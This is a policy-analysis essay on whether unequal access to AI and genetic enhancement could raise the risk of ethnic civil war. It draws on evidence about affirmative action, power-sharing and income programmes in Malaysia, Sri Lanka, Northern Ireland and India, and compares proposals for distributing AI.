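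Carvalho accepts that cheap AI models would make it harder for a few companies to dominate the economy. But he thinks workers replaced by machines would be in a weaker political position no matter who sold the machines, so lower prices wouldn't solve this part of the problem.

Oil states are a partial test, because their rulers depend much less on citizens' labour than most governments do. In 2011, as revolts spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on wages, housing and benefits. This suggests fear of revolt can be enough to make rulers share wealth, even when they don't need their citizens' labour much. For Carvalho's outcome to occur, AI would have to remove that fear too, probably by replacing most soldiers and police or by letting a small loyal force put down a revolt.

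The elite would also have to stay united. If generals, politicians and company owners competed to control the AI systems, the losers might still command troops. Heath's scenario of displaced professionals applies to an earlier stage of this process, when AI has taken over many careers but people still run the army and the ministries.

Civil war could be more likely while the weaker group can still fight. A group that expects to be helpless in ten years has a reason to fight now, and it can't easily trust a promise that the stronger side will treat it well later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In Iraq, for example, Sunni insurgents fought partly because they feared Shia domination. A rapid shift in AI power might therefore be more dangerous than a large but stable advantage.

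Civil war data would show a country under complete domination as peaceful. If the government killed unarmed Greens, UCDP would record the deaths as one-sided violence, which it counts separately from armed conflict.

### Violence over AI so far

In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Police found a manifesto that called for the killing of AI executives and investors, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). San Francisco police have also responded to several threats against staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

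Much of the other trouble concerns data centres. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* relays a Guardian report that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis council member and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, warns that attackers may turn to local officials as executives hire more guards. It has already found some of the most threatening language in disputes over where to build data centres. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats to local officials and arrests at public meetings.

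*Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in September 2026 that protesters had ransacked a lab and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. Dutch police arrested hundreds of people after a protest at a Microsoft data centre turned violent (Tom's Hardware, *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*). Arrests are a poor measure of violence, though, because most of the people arrested at American data centre protests up to early August had acted peacefully (Morales, 2026, *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far*).

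This is far from civil war, even by UCDP's lower threshold. The reports describe lone attackers, threats, vandalism and protests, and many of the targets are companies. None describes a rebel organisation with fighters and territory.

The attackers and protesters also have different grievances from the ones an access gap would produce. Like the radicals Jedlička imagines, they want less AI, or at least no data centre nearby. People from different ethnic groups share their opposition.

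Hostility to technology could still worsen other conflicts. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that linked fear of technology among American adults to support for political violence. It also describes how existing extremist movements, from anarchists to eco-fascists, adopt hostility to technology as another reason to fight. An ethnic rebel movement could do the same, for example by blaming the Blues for a data centre that used up the Greens' water.

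Protesters burned a data centre in Nepal in 2025, during unrest that had more to do with corruption and unemployment than with AI. The Soufan Center (2025) notes that it wasn't an AI data centre, but thinks such buildings could become symbolic targets if people come to blame AI for unemployment and inequality.

Governments could make the violence worse by treating all opponents of AI as extremists. Researchers quoted by AlterNet warn that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters could push more of them towards violence. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports a related concern that when companies describe AI as both disruptive and inevitable, some people may conclude that ordinary politics can't protect them.

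## Have policies that reduce group inequality prevented violence?

Some policies that reduce group inequality have probably prevented violence. The best evidence is for giving excluded groups a share of central government. Quotas in jobs and education have often narrowed gaps between groups, but few researchers have tested whether quotas prevent wars. In Sri Lanka, a change in university admissions strengthened support for a rebellion.

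A policy's effect is hard to work out because governments choose when to make concessions and to whom, and the risk of war can affect both choices.

### Direct, indirect and integrationist policies

Stewart directed CRISE, an Oxford research centre on inequality and ethnicity. CRISE's *Combating horizontal inequalities through affirmative action* divides policies for reducing group inequality into direct, indirect and integrationist ones.

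A direct policy gives jobs, university places or assets to members of a named group, usually through a quota or target. Suppose Greens are 20 per cent of the population but hold 5 per cent of civil service posts. The government could reserve a fifth of all new appointments for them. CRISE thinks this approach can narrow gaps relatively quickly, but it can still take decades. If 4 per cent of posts become vacant each year, the Greens' share would reach only about 10 per cent after ten years. Direct policies are also the most controversial kind almost everywhere, because officials have to classify everyone as Green or Blue, and Blues who miss out on jobs can easily blame Greens.

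An indirect policy helps everyone who is poor, or everyone in a poor region, for example by building roads in the north. Greens gain most because more of them qualify. *Policies towards horizontal inequalities* recommends this approach where possible, because it doesn't draw attention to people's identities. But it targets Greens less precisely. Money for the north misses Greens who have moved to the capital, and regional spending does little to narrow the gap between the groups where they live side by side.

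An integrationist policy tries to make ethnicity matter less, rather than to narrow the gap directly, in the hope that Greens will then find it easier to get ahead. Tanzania is probably the best-known example. President Julius Nyerere promoted Swahili, which belongs to no large ethnic group, as the language of government and primary schools, and teachers encouraged children to think of themselves as Tanzanians. The economist Edward Miguel compared a rural district there with a similar one in Kenya, where politics was much more ethnic. Ethnically mixed communities raised less money for their schools than uniform ones in the Kenyan district, but not in the Tanzanian one. Two districts are not much evidence, and school funding is very different from war. Still, Nyerere's policy may help explain why people in Mtwara put up with being poor for so long without violence.

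Business ties might have a similar effect. Jha, a political economist, recommends business incubators that bring together groups with complementary skills, and sees promise in financial approaches. Before the 2015 Israeli election, he and Moses Shayo gave people shares to trade, including some in Palestinian companies, and these people became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace talks.

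Integration can easily become a way for one group to impose its identity on another. Turkey tried for decades to turn Kurds into Turks and restricted the use of Kurdish, and in 1984 Kurdish rebels began a war that lasted about forty years. A government that refuses to count people by ethnicity also can't tell whether the gap between groups is closing. Stewart recommends collecting data by cultural group.

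### Malaysia after the 1969 riots

In May 1969, after an election in which opposition parties with mainly Chinese support did well, riots in Kuala Lumpur killed 196 people by the official count. Most of the dead were Chinese. Malays and other indigenous peoples, together called Bumiputera, made up a little over half the population, and Malays led the government. But the average Chinese household earned about 2.3 times as much as the average Malay household.

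The government responded with the New Economic Policy, which ran from 1971 to 1990. It aimed to reduce poverty in every group and to break the link between race and occupation. Officials favoured Bumiputera for university places, government jobs, contracts and licences. They also set a target for Bumiputera to own 30 per cent of company shares by 1990, up from about 2 per cent.

By 1990, Bumiputera owned about 19 per cent of corporate shares, and Chinese households earned about 1.7 times as much as Bumiputera ones. Poverty in peninsular Malaysia had fallen from about half of households to about 15 per cent. Malaysia has had no riots on the scale of those in 1969 since that year.

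The Chinese did not have to become poorer for this to happen. Their share of company ownership rose from about 27 to about 45 per cent, while foreign investors' share fell from 63 to 25 per cent. The economy grew by nearly 7 per cent a year, so the government could give Malays a large share of the gains without taking away much of what Chinese families had. University places were an exception. The Bumiputera share of students rose from about 40 per cent in 1970 to more than 60 per cent by 1980, and many Chinese families resented the quotas and paid for their children to study abroad.

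Nobody can say how much of the peace was due to the policy. In the same few years, the government brought more parties into its coalition and made it a crime to question the special position of Malays. Fast economic growth might also have kept the peace without quotas. The policy helped a group that already led the state, so it doesn't show whether quotas can stop an excluded group from rebelling.

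### Sri Lanka's university places

Sri Lanka's government faced a similar problem at about the same time and handled it much worse. The Sinhalese were 72 per cent of the population in 1971 and controlled the state. Sri Lankan Tamils were 11 per cent, but in 1969–70 Tamil students won nearly half the places in medicine and engineering. DeVotta (2022), in *Standardization and ethnocracy in Sri Lanka*, attributes this partly to the good schools that American missionaries had founded around Jaffna in the north, where the dry land gave people few other ways to get ahead.

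Under a policy it called standardisation, the government began to set different entry marks for students who took their exams in Sinhala and in Tamil. In 1971, a Tamil candidate needed 250 marks to study medicine and a Sinhalese candidate 229. Arts courses required 170 marks from Tamils and 187 from Sinhalese. Some officials defended the policy by claiming that Tamil examiners marked too generously, which turned out to be false. According to DeVotta, education officials also secretly lowered Tamil students' scores in certain subjects. In 1974, the government added quotas for each district, which hurt Jaffna because its share of qualified candidates was far larger than its share of the population.

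| Year of admission | Tamil share of medical places | Tamil share of engineering places | Tamils admitted to all courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | 49% | 48% | 491 |
| 1971–72 | 39% | 35% | 466 |
| 1973 | 37% | 24% | 483 |
| 1974 | 26% | 16% | 520 |
| 1975 | 17% | 14% | 479 |
| 1977 | 28% | 19% | 579 |

The total number of Tamils entering university (last column) fell by only twelve between 1969–70 and 1975, because more of them got into arts courses. The number entering medicine and engineering fell from 184 to 84. Tamils lost about a hundred places a year in these courses, in a country of more than 12 million people, yet the policy became one of the best-known grievances of the separatist movement.

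Most Tamils in Jaffna were farmers whose children were unlikely to become doctors. But the families who lost places were influential and could present the loss as an attack on all Tamils. Tamils had plenty of other evidence for that view. Sinhala had been the only official language since 1956, and mobs had attacked Tamils that year and in 1958. Between 1956 and 1970, the Tamil share of the bureaucracy fell from 30 to 5 per cent, and their share of the armed forces fell from 40 to 1 per cent.

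For this reason, DeVotta thinks standardisation was neither necessary nor sufficient for the civil war, which began in 1983 and killed more than 100,000 people. Young Tamils were discussing secession before the policy began, and the student group that later became the Tamil Tigers dates from 1970. He thinks unemployment was more directly connected with the rise of the militants. The historian C. R. de Silva, writing in 1974, gave the university rules more weight and thought the district quotas did even more damage than the different marks. Both accept that the policy strengthened the separatists, but we can't know what would have happened without it.

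Standardisation was also hard to undo. A new government scrapped it after winning the 1977 election, but Sinhalese students protested in the streets, and the government then admitted everyone who qualified under either the old rules or the new ones. District quotas survived, and many students from Jaffna now benefit from them because the war drove so many educated Tamils abroad.

Sri Lanka is the closest precedent for a dispute over access to cognitive advantages, because its government rationed the training that led to the best careers. Malaysia did something similar to its Chinese minority and had no civil war, but Chinese parties sat in the Malaysian government, Chinese families could do well in private business, and they had no homeland of their own to fight for. Tamils in northern Sri Lanka had a homeland and depended heavily on government jobs, which they were losing.

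### Fair employment in Northern Ireland

In 1971, 17 per cent of Catholic men in Northern Ireland were unemployed, compared with 7 per cent of Protestant men. Parliament banned religious discrimination at work in 1976, during the conflict known as the Troubles, but the law was weak and the gap remained wide. A much stronger law in 1989 required all but the smallest employers to record the religion of their staff, report it every year, and review their hiring practices every three years. If Catholics or Protestants were underrepresented, the employer had to take steps such as advertising more widely. The law set no quotas, and employers still had to choose the best candidate.

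The Catholic share of the workforce that employers reported on rose from about 35 per cent in 1990 to about half by 2020. Some of that increase happened because Catholics were a growing share of the working-age population.

The law can't have caused the biggest fall in violence, because killings peaked in 1972 and had dropped by about four fifths by 1980. The Irish Republican Army declared a ceasefire in 1994, and in 1998 most parties signed a peace agreement that gave Catholics and Protestants a joint government. Fairer hiring may have made that agreement easier to reach and to keep, but better policing, British and Irish diplomacy, and exhaustion after three decades of fighting may have helped too.

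The police did use a quota. From 2001 to 2011, half of all new recruits had to be Catholic, and the Catholic share of officers rose from 8 to about 30 per cent. Many unionists objected, but the rule was temporary and the government let it lapse.

### Sharing power

Ted Gurr, a political scientist who had studied minorities around the world, predicted in 2000 that ethnic wars would continue to decline because governments had become more willing to compromise. Cederman, Gleditsch and Wucherpfennig (2016), in *Predicting the Decline of Ethnic Civil War*, tested his explanation with data up to 2013. They compared groups that gained a concession after 1993, such as seats in the central government, with groups that started in the same position but didn't gain it. They counted a group as having a concession only while it remained in place.

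The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios. The middle column is for groups at peace and the last one for groups already fighting.

| Change | Odds that a new conflict begins | Odds that fighting ends |
|---|---|---|
| Official discrimination ends | 0.33 (borderline) | 7.8 |
| Group gains regional autonomy | 0.66 (not significant) | 10.9 |
| Group gains a share of central power | 0.26 | 3.1 (borderline) |
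| Country becomes a full democracy | 0.15 | 1.6 (not significant) |
| Peacekeepers are present | not tested | 1.7 (borderline) |

Gaining a share of central power cuts the odds of a new conflict by about three quarters, although the true reduction could be from about 30 to 90 per cent. Autonomy seems to help more with ending wars than with preventing them. This fits another result Selway describes, that groups with their own regional institutions but no part in central government were more likely to fight for secession. A regional parliament gives a group a budget and an organisation, and without ministers in the capital it has less reason to stay in the country.

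Cederman and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't an experiment. They think governments mostly make concessions to groups that are likely to fight, which would mean the true effect is larger than their estimate. But Roessler found that African rulers tend to shut such groups out, which suggests the effect could be smaller than estimated.

In a further test, they fitted a model to the years up to 1999 and used it to estimate how many groups would be fighting in each year from 2000 to 2013. Its estimates were typically off by about five groups, compared with about fourteen for a model that simply continued the earlier upward trend. This is encouraging, but the trend was a weak benchmark, and the better model used actual data on inclusion after 1999, which a forecaster in 1999 would not have had. The decline has since ended, as Uppsala's record count for 2025 shows.

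Power-sharing also has dangers. Wimmer, Cederman and Min found that violent infighting becomes more likely when many rival elites share a divided state. Lebanon's leaders agreed in 1943 to divide the top offices between religious communities and to give Christians six seats in parliament for every five held by others. The ratio stayed the same as the population changed, and Muslim resentment of it was one of several causes of the civil war that began in 1975.

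Elections alone don't seem to be enough either. Østby (2007), in *Horizontal Inequalities, the Political Environment and Civil Conflict*, studied 55 developing countries and found that where regions were very unequal in education, a democracy was about twice as likely to face conflict as an autocracy. People in a democracy are freer to organise around a grievance. The finding is hard to reconcile with the large benefit of democracy in the table, unless the countries that became full democracies also acted to reduce their regional gaps. Østby concludes that governments have to be economically as well as politically inclusive.

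### Quotas and backlash

Gisselquist, Kim and colleagues (2025) catalogue affirmative action policies in 81 countries. These policies often achieve their aims. *Does affirmative action address ethnic inequality?* (2023) reviews 194 studies, nearly two thirds of which came to a positive conclusion, though few could establish cause. Another review, *Affirmative action* (2022), describes the evidence on conflict as limited and the results as mixed.

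Reducing inequality could lead the group losing its advantage to attack the group that gains. Belmonte, Ticchi and Ubaldi (2025), in *Affirmative Actions, Economic Insecurity, and Ethnic Conflicts*, looked for this effect in South Africa. In 2007, the government adopted detailed standards for checking whether firms were hiring and promoting black South Africans. White people with little education had the most to lose, since apartheid had protected them from competition. The researchers compared places with many such people to places with few, before and after the change, so that anything affecting the whole country equally would cancel out.

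Support for far-right parties rose more in areas with more white people with little education, especially near the former "homelands" to which the apartheid government had confined much of the black population. In surveys, white people with little education became about 9 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the far right. They also became more pessimistic about their own finances. But the backlash soon faded, and Belmonte and colleagues found no rise in ethnic conflict. They recommend combining affirmative action with measures that make the losing group more secure.

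India reserves the post of village council head for members of the Scheduled Castes, the groups once called untouchable, in a rotating set of villages. GlobalDev, a blog about development research, reports that higher-caste households in those villages described more conflict between castes, but no more crime. The increase in conflict seems to have been temporary. *Mandated Representation and Low Level Conflict* (Old, 2021) found that reserved seats in larger constituencies were associated with less conflict, while reserved village posts were associated with slightly more, if there was any difference. Constituency politicians can run again and need votes from other castes. Village council heads who will soon lose the job because the reservation rotates have less reason to please everyone.

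Quotas have reduced insurgent violence in at least one place, but apparently not only by removing grievances. *Descriptive representation and conflict reduction* compares areas on either side of a boundary in Chhattisgarh, a centre of India's Maoist rebellion, where only one side had reserved seats in local government. Maoist violence fell on that side. Economic gains and greater trust in the state don't explain the whole effect. The new local politicians seem to have given the security forces better information about the rebels.

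### Paying people in bad years

India's rural employment guarantee, which began in 2006, offers every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. It addresses group inequality only indirectly, because anyone in the countryside can apply, but members of low castes and indigenous tribes have done a large share of the work. Maoist insurgents recruit heavily from the same groups.

Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, used the monsoon to test whether the programme reduced violence. Violence doesn't affect rainfall, so a dry year is close to a natural experiment in how lower farm incomes affect conflict. Before the programme, a poor monsoon lowered farm wages and was followed by more conflict, mainly in Maoist areas. Once people could apply for guaranteed work, the link between rainfall and conflict disappeared. Esposito and Wright (2025), in *Public policies for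 peace*, note that the change was clearest where more people took up the work in dry years, as you would expect if the programme's wages were the reason.

The programme probably worked as insurance, by preventing a bad harvest from leaving tribal villagers so poor that they had nothing to lose by fighting. It could do this without making them as rich as other Indians. The rainfall method can't show whether the programme also reduced the Maoists' older grievances about land.

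Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann found that violence rose at first when the programme reached a district, with more attacks by police on Maoists and more by Maoists on civilians. They suspect that villagers who expected to benefit began informing on the rebels. In the Philippines, Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston compared towns just poor enough to qualify for a development programme with towns that narrowly missed out. Casualties also rose in the towns that qualified, apparently because insurgents wanted to stop a programme that might weaken their support. Cash payments to poor Filipino families reduced violence in a randomised trial, perhaps because rebels can attack a building site or a public meeting more easily than thousands of separate payments.

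The payments may prevent violence only while they continue. Esposito and Wright report that losing a job in Brazil made men 23 per cent more likely to commit a crime in the following year. Unemployment benefits cancelled out this increase, but only until they ended. These findings are about crime, not rebellion, and job programmes in countries at war have had mixed results. There is hardly any good quantitative evidence on whether expanding education reduces conflict in poor countries.

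### When greater equality came with more violence

Selway warns policymakers that making groups more equal can worsen conflict. The cases he cites, mostly riots and fighting between communities, suggest that this happens under a few conditions.

The link between group inequality and violence may depend on whether one ethnic group forms a dominant majority. Selway and Gubler compared countries and found that group inequality was associated with more riots where the population was a mixture of many groups, but with fewer where a single group dominated. This fits the argument of Gubler and colleagues that majorities feel threatened when a minority catches up. Another study found that political inequality between groups in Africa was associated with less communal violence, perhaps because weaker groups are afraid to start a fight.

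The kind of equality that is growing also seems to matter. In Indonesia, violence rose when groups became less equal in school enrolment or unemployment, but also when they became more equal in household spending and nutrition. If this pattern is real, people may accept that everyone should have a chance but resent their rivals' success. The pattern may not be real, though, because eight studies of violence in Indonesia measured inequality in different ways and reached conflicting conclusions.

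Selway cites Graham Brown's suggestion that fighting between communities may also turn into rebellion against the state when the state seems to favour one group. This happened in Sri Lanka but not in Malaysia.

### What the more successful policies had in common

The policies with the best records mostly gave the poorer group something without taking much from the richer one. In Malaysia, Bumiputera and Chinese investors both gained at the expense of foreign owners. India's employment guarantee cost taxpayers money, but no farmer lost a job because of it.

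The groups affected usually also had some part in government. Ethnic Chinese ministers in Malaysia couldn't stop the New Economic Policy, but they could bargain over how it worked. In Northern Ireland, fair employment law had its strongest effects alongside a settlement both communities voted for. Stewart and Langer stress that the political system has to back such policies fully. A half-hearted policy can be worse than none, as the wavering governments of Georgia and Russia found. Sri Lanka changed its admission rules four times between 1970 and 1976, which gave every group a reason to keep protesting.

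Applying the same rules to every group probably helps prevent violence. Northern Irish employers had to count both the Protestants and the Catholics in their workforce, and members of either group could complain of discrimination. But equal treatment can't be essential, since Malaysia openly favoured one group for twenty years without a war.

Sri Lanka could have followed the Malaysian example at a modest cost. It would have needed exactly 100 more places in medicine and engineering to admit as many Sinhalese students as it did in 1975 without reducing the number of Tamils. Its universities took in about 3,500 students that year. Still, training doctors and engineers is expensive, and the country was short of money. The extra places would have removed one of the separatists' arguments, but they might not have prevented the war, because Tamils would still have had the language law and the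 closed civil service to protest about.

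## Which ways of distributing AI and enhancement would lower the risk?

Raising a poor group's earnings faster than other people's, or including that group in central government, would probably do more to prevent civil war than giving everyone free AI. This judgement is based on past disputes over jobs, university places and power, because nobody has tested how the distribution of AI or genetic enhancement affects violence.

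Those disputes suggest four tests for any proposal:

1. Does it narrow the gap between groups? A policy can make individuals more equal and leave Greens as far behind Blues as before.
2. Can people see that it is fair? People who think the government wrongs their group are more likely to support violence than people who only think their group is poor.
3. Does it avoid a backlash from the group that loses rank? Sri Lanka's university quotas cost Tamils few places but helped the separatists.
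4. Does it reduce political exclusion? Excluded groups have about three times the odds of rebelling.

Bahgat and colleagues give governments similar advice. They recommend sharing political and economic power between groups, distributing public services fairly, and recognising cultural identities.

Judged roughly by the four tests, the main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Narrows the gap? | Visibly fair? | Avoids a backlash? | Reduces exclusion? |
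|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic AI for everyone | A little | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI in minority languages | Somewhat | Yes | Mostly | A little |
| Public computing power | Only if poor regions get it | Most people wouldn't notice it | Yes | No |
| Dividends from AI income | Yes, if they are large | Yes | Depends on who pays | No |
| Genetic enhancement subsidised for one group | Barely, and decades later | No | No | No |
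| Restrictions on genetic enhancement | Prevent a small future gap | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Seats in the bodies that govern AI | Indirectly | Yes | Uncertain | Partly |

### Five outcomes in the invented country

In the invented country, Blue incomes start at 100 and Green incomes at 60. If AI raises Blue incomes by half and leaves Green incomes unchanged, the wider gap multiplies the Greens' odds of rebelling by about 2.14 in Cederman and colleagues' main model. The table compares this with four other outcomes. Its last column also accounts for growth in national income, assuming that growth reduces the odds of rebellion as much as comparisons between countries suggest.

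| Outcome | Blue income | Green income | Odds ratio, gap only | Odds ratio, gap and growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 150 | 60 | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| A 20% income tax, paid back as an equal dividend | 146 | 74 | 1.29 | 0.94 |
| Half of the AI gains, paid out as an equal dividend | 145 | 80 | 1.13 | 0.82 |
| Both groups gain by half | 150 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Green incomes double, Blue incomes rise by half | 150 | 120 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

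The income tax takes 30 from each Blue and 12 from each Green. Blues are four fifths of the population, so the average payment is 26.4, and everyone receives that amount. Greens end up 24 per cent richer than they would be without the policy, while Blues lose only 2.4 per cent, because four Blues share the cost of helping each Green. If the groups were the same size, Blues would lose 6 per cent. Returning the Greens' odds to their original level would take a tax of about 36 per cent.

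Equal access isn't enough to lower the risk. In the fourth row, AI helps both groups in the same proportion, but Greens still earn 60 per cent of what Blues earn. The existing risk from that gap therefore remains, and only the last outcome reduces it.

The two dividend rows go beyond the evidence, because Cederman and colleagues' wealth data measure what each group's area produces. A dividend raises only what Greens can spend, so by that measure the gap would not change and the odds ratio would still be 2.14. The lower figures assume that money from the government calms people as much as money they earn themselves, which might not be true. People in Mtwara wanted the gas to supply industries in their own region, and payments from the national government might not have satisfied them.

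Political inclusion could matter more than any of these payments. Suppose the Greens had nobody in central government before the boom, then gained a share of power while the income gap opened in full. In the main model, their odds of conflict would be about two thirds of what they were before the boom. That result comes from comparing groups in different situations, not from an experiment, but it suggests that a government able to make only one reform should give excluded groups a share of central power.

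### A basic level of AI for everyone

South Korea is trying to provide universal access to AI. It plans to launch a free public chatbot on 15 December 2026, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). The chatbot will help with taxes and government certificates, and the science minister says it will be almost 90 per cent as good as some foreign companies' paid services. President Lee Jae-myung has suggested that users could earn a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI.

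The promise of unlimited use may be hard to keep. The government planned to give each company running the service 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, calculates that this many chips could serve about 18.4 million people a day if each asked four short questions and the companies used a medium-sized model. But about 23 million Koreans already use generative AI, and the chips would serve fewer people with larger models or longer conversations. The government also wants to offer every citizen a personal agent from 2027, which would probably need far more computing than a chatbot.

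Malta made a deal in May 2026 to buy access from OpenAI. Citizens who complete a short course get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, according to Kancelaria Skarbiec's *Access to Artificial Intelligence as an Economic Advantage*. In a divided country, conditions like these could exclude people. A course taught only in the Blues' language would keep out the Greens who most need help. An offer limited to citizens would also miss people whom the state refuses to recognise, such as the roughly 120,000 Kurds whom Syria stripped of citizenship in 1962.

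Proposals for broad access to AI differ mainly in who would supply it. According to Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, OpenAI has called for a "Right to AI" with a strong baseline for everyone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested giving each citizen a monthly share of a future model. Tech Policy Press' *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* objects that this would give one company too much control. It proposes that the American government issue tokens that people could spend with any certified provider. The EU's AI Act doesn't create a right to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Should AI access be treated as a civil right across generations?*.

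*Agentic Inequality* discusses a more demanding idea, "universal basic agency". It treats AI agents as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their aims in life. Everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to make a real difference, though people could still buy better ones or more of them. The paper leaves open how good the basic agent should be, and whether governments should run their own agents or subsidise private ones. It warns that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and make it hard for people to switch.

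Relying on a single provider would be especially dangerous in a country with a history of conflict. A Blue government that ran the Greens' only affordable agent could read their requests or switch the service off during protests. Tokens that work with several companies would reduce this danger, at least if the government didn't control all of them.

Giving everyone basic access looks fair and should provoke little backlash, because everybody gets the same thing and nobody has to give anything up. It does less to narrow the gap. An agent 90 per cent as good as the best can fill in a form, but may still lose a negotiation with a better one, as the weaker agents did in Anthropic's market. Websites can also refuse to deal with agents at all. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes how Amazon, WhatsApp and other platforms ban automated access in their terms of service.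 An American court's preliminary ruling in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity suggests that agents may need the platform's permission as well as the user's. The paper proposes that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. Without such a rule, a free agent could be much less useful than it seems.

South Korea could show whether free access to AI leads to more equal incomes, if anyone measures that. In September 2026, *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, from the Korea Economic Institute of America, pointed out that the country did not yet have a way to evaluate how the systems affect hiring, credit and public services. South Korea won't provide much evidence on civil war, because it has no large ethnic minority with a history of rebellion.

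### AI that works in minority languages

Improving AI in the Greens' language would mostly benefit Greens without anyone having to classify them, and any Blue who learned the language could use the same tools. This indirect policy would reach its intended group unusually well. It can also be cheap, since Sarvam's tokenizer removed most of the extra cost of processing Odia text.

Several groups have already tried to make AI available in more languages. In 2022, India's government launched Bhashini, a translation programme for the country's 22 officially listed languages. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media asked volunteers to read phrases aloud and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition and kept control of the data. A project like that gives a group some say in the technology as well as access to it.

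A Green child with a tutor that explains mathematics in Green, and teaches the Blues' language too, should have a better chance at the exams that lead to government jobs. Bilingual schools give a rough idea of the possible benefits. *Policies towards horizontal inequalities* reports that in Burkina Faso, 72 per cent of pupils in bilingual schools earned a primary certificate, compared with 14 per cent in schools that taught in only one language. The cost per successful pupil was also about a quarter lower in the bilingual schools. The two kinds of school probably differed in other ways, so language may not explain the whole difference.

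A government that calls itself neutral and buys one system for everyone may not look neutral to Greens. According to the same paper, minorities sometimes see official neutrality as a way to keep the majority's culture dominant. Supporting minority languages visibly addresses this complaint. Some Blues may object to the cost, but they lose no jobs or university places.

### Public computing power

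Universities, nonprofits and open-source projects often can't afford the computers needed to train and run AI, according to Lawfare, because their work benefits everyone but earns them little. In 2024, the United States began a pilot scheme to give researchers computing power. India's government rents chips to researchers and start-ups at subsidised rates.

Without a rule about location, most of this capacity would probably go to the best universities and companies, which are often in the dominant group's cities. *Policies towards horizontal inequalities* suggests looking separately at who builds a public facility, who works in it and who uses it. A data centre in the Greens' region could exclude Greens in all three ways if a Blue firm built it, a few Blue engineers ran it, and companies in the capital used it. It might then cause more resentment than having no data centre.

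Fortune (2026) compares the problem to rural electricity in the United States. In the 1930s, only about 10 per cent of rural Americans had power, while nearly everyone in the cities did. Public loans to local cooperatives later closed most of that gap. This is a hopeful precedent for widening access, though access to power alone doesn't bring industry to a region. In Ghana, governments and charities invested in the north for years, but less than 1 per cent of foreign private capital went there.

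Computing power can also go directly to a group's own institutions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced free licences, which normally cost $15 per user per month, and half-price usage for American governments at every level, including tribal ones. This is a small benefit from a company that wants customers, but a tribal government can decide for itself how to use it.

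### A share of the income from AI

Senator Bernie Sanders wants every major American AI company to put half of its stock into a public fund. Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that Altman, who once favoured a universal basic income, now prefers "collective ownership" of computing power, shares or something similar. Stanford objects in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* that such plans leave the shares with the government and don't explain how citizens would get any money.

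Since 1982, a state fund in Alaska has shared oil wealth by paying nearly every resident the same amount each year, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Everyone knows what everyone else gets, so people can easily see that a fund like this is fair.

Most countries at risk of civil war have no leading AI company whose shares they could take. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* therefore proposes a global fund that would pay a basic income everywhere. No such fund exists, and American voters may not want to send half their companies' profits abroad.

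Whether a dividend causes a backlash depends on who pays for it. Foreign owners paid for much of Malaysia's redistribution, and in the invented country many Blues would each pay a little. If nearly all the AI income came from one region with its own language and flag, its people might think they were supporting everyone else, as many Slovenes did. A Blue government could also cut the dividend at any time, so Greens with no ministers would have good reason to doubt it would last.

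### Subsidising or restricting genetic enhancement

Philosophers and lawyers began debating access to genetic enhancement before the technology existed. Fukuyama wanted governments to restrict it. The legal scholar Maxwell Mehlman proposed a lottery, so that some poor families would get it along with the rich. Buchanan, with two colleagues, proposed an international institution that would help valuable innovations spread quickly, for example by rewarding companies that made them cheap.

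Subsidizing embryo selection would do very little to reduce group inequality at present. If every Green family in the invented country selected among ten embryos, and no Blue family did, Green incomes might eventually rise by about 10 per cent. That would lower the Greens' odds ratio from 2.14 to about 1.7, but not before the 2060s. In a country where the average income is $1,500 a year, screening and IVF for one child would cost more than ten years' income at American prices, and the same money could pay for a great deal of schooling.

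Offering the subsidy only to Greens would do more harm than good, because many Greens would conclude that the government thought their genes needed improving, even if officials meant well. The history of eugenics would give them reason to be suspicious. A subsidy for everyone would avoid the insult but could still favour Blues if the genetic scores worked better for their ancestry or if Blues lived nearer the clinics.

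Restrictions are hard to enforce when patients or their data can cross a border. British clinics may test embryos only for approved serious conditions, but some patients have asked for their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to an American company for ranking. The rule still keeps the practice rare. Embryo selection is predicted to add only a few IQ points, so people lose little by waiting. But if the technology became much stronger or prevented serious diseases, a ban would deny large benefits to children in both groups.

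A law that stopped employers, schools and armies from selecting people by genetic score may be the more urgent protection. It would cost almost nothing now and would make it harder for enhanced people to become a separate class.

### Seats where governments decide about AI

No government seems to have reserved seats for ethnic groups on an AI regulator, and the nearest models are older. Nigeria's constitution requires federal appointments to balance regions and ethnic groups. Ghana's Council of State, which advises the president on important appointments, has members from every region. In 2019, an alliance of Indigenous researchers published principles that would give Indigenous peoples authority over data about themselves.

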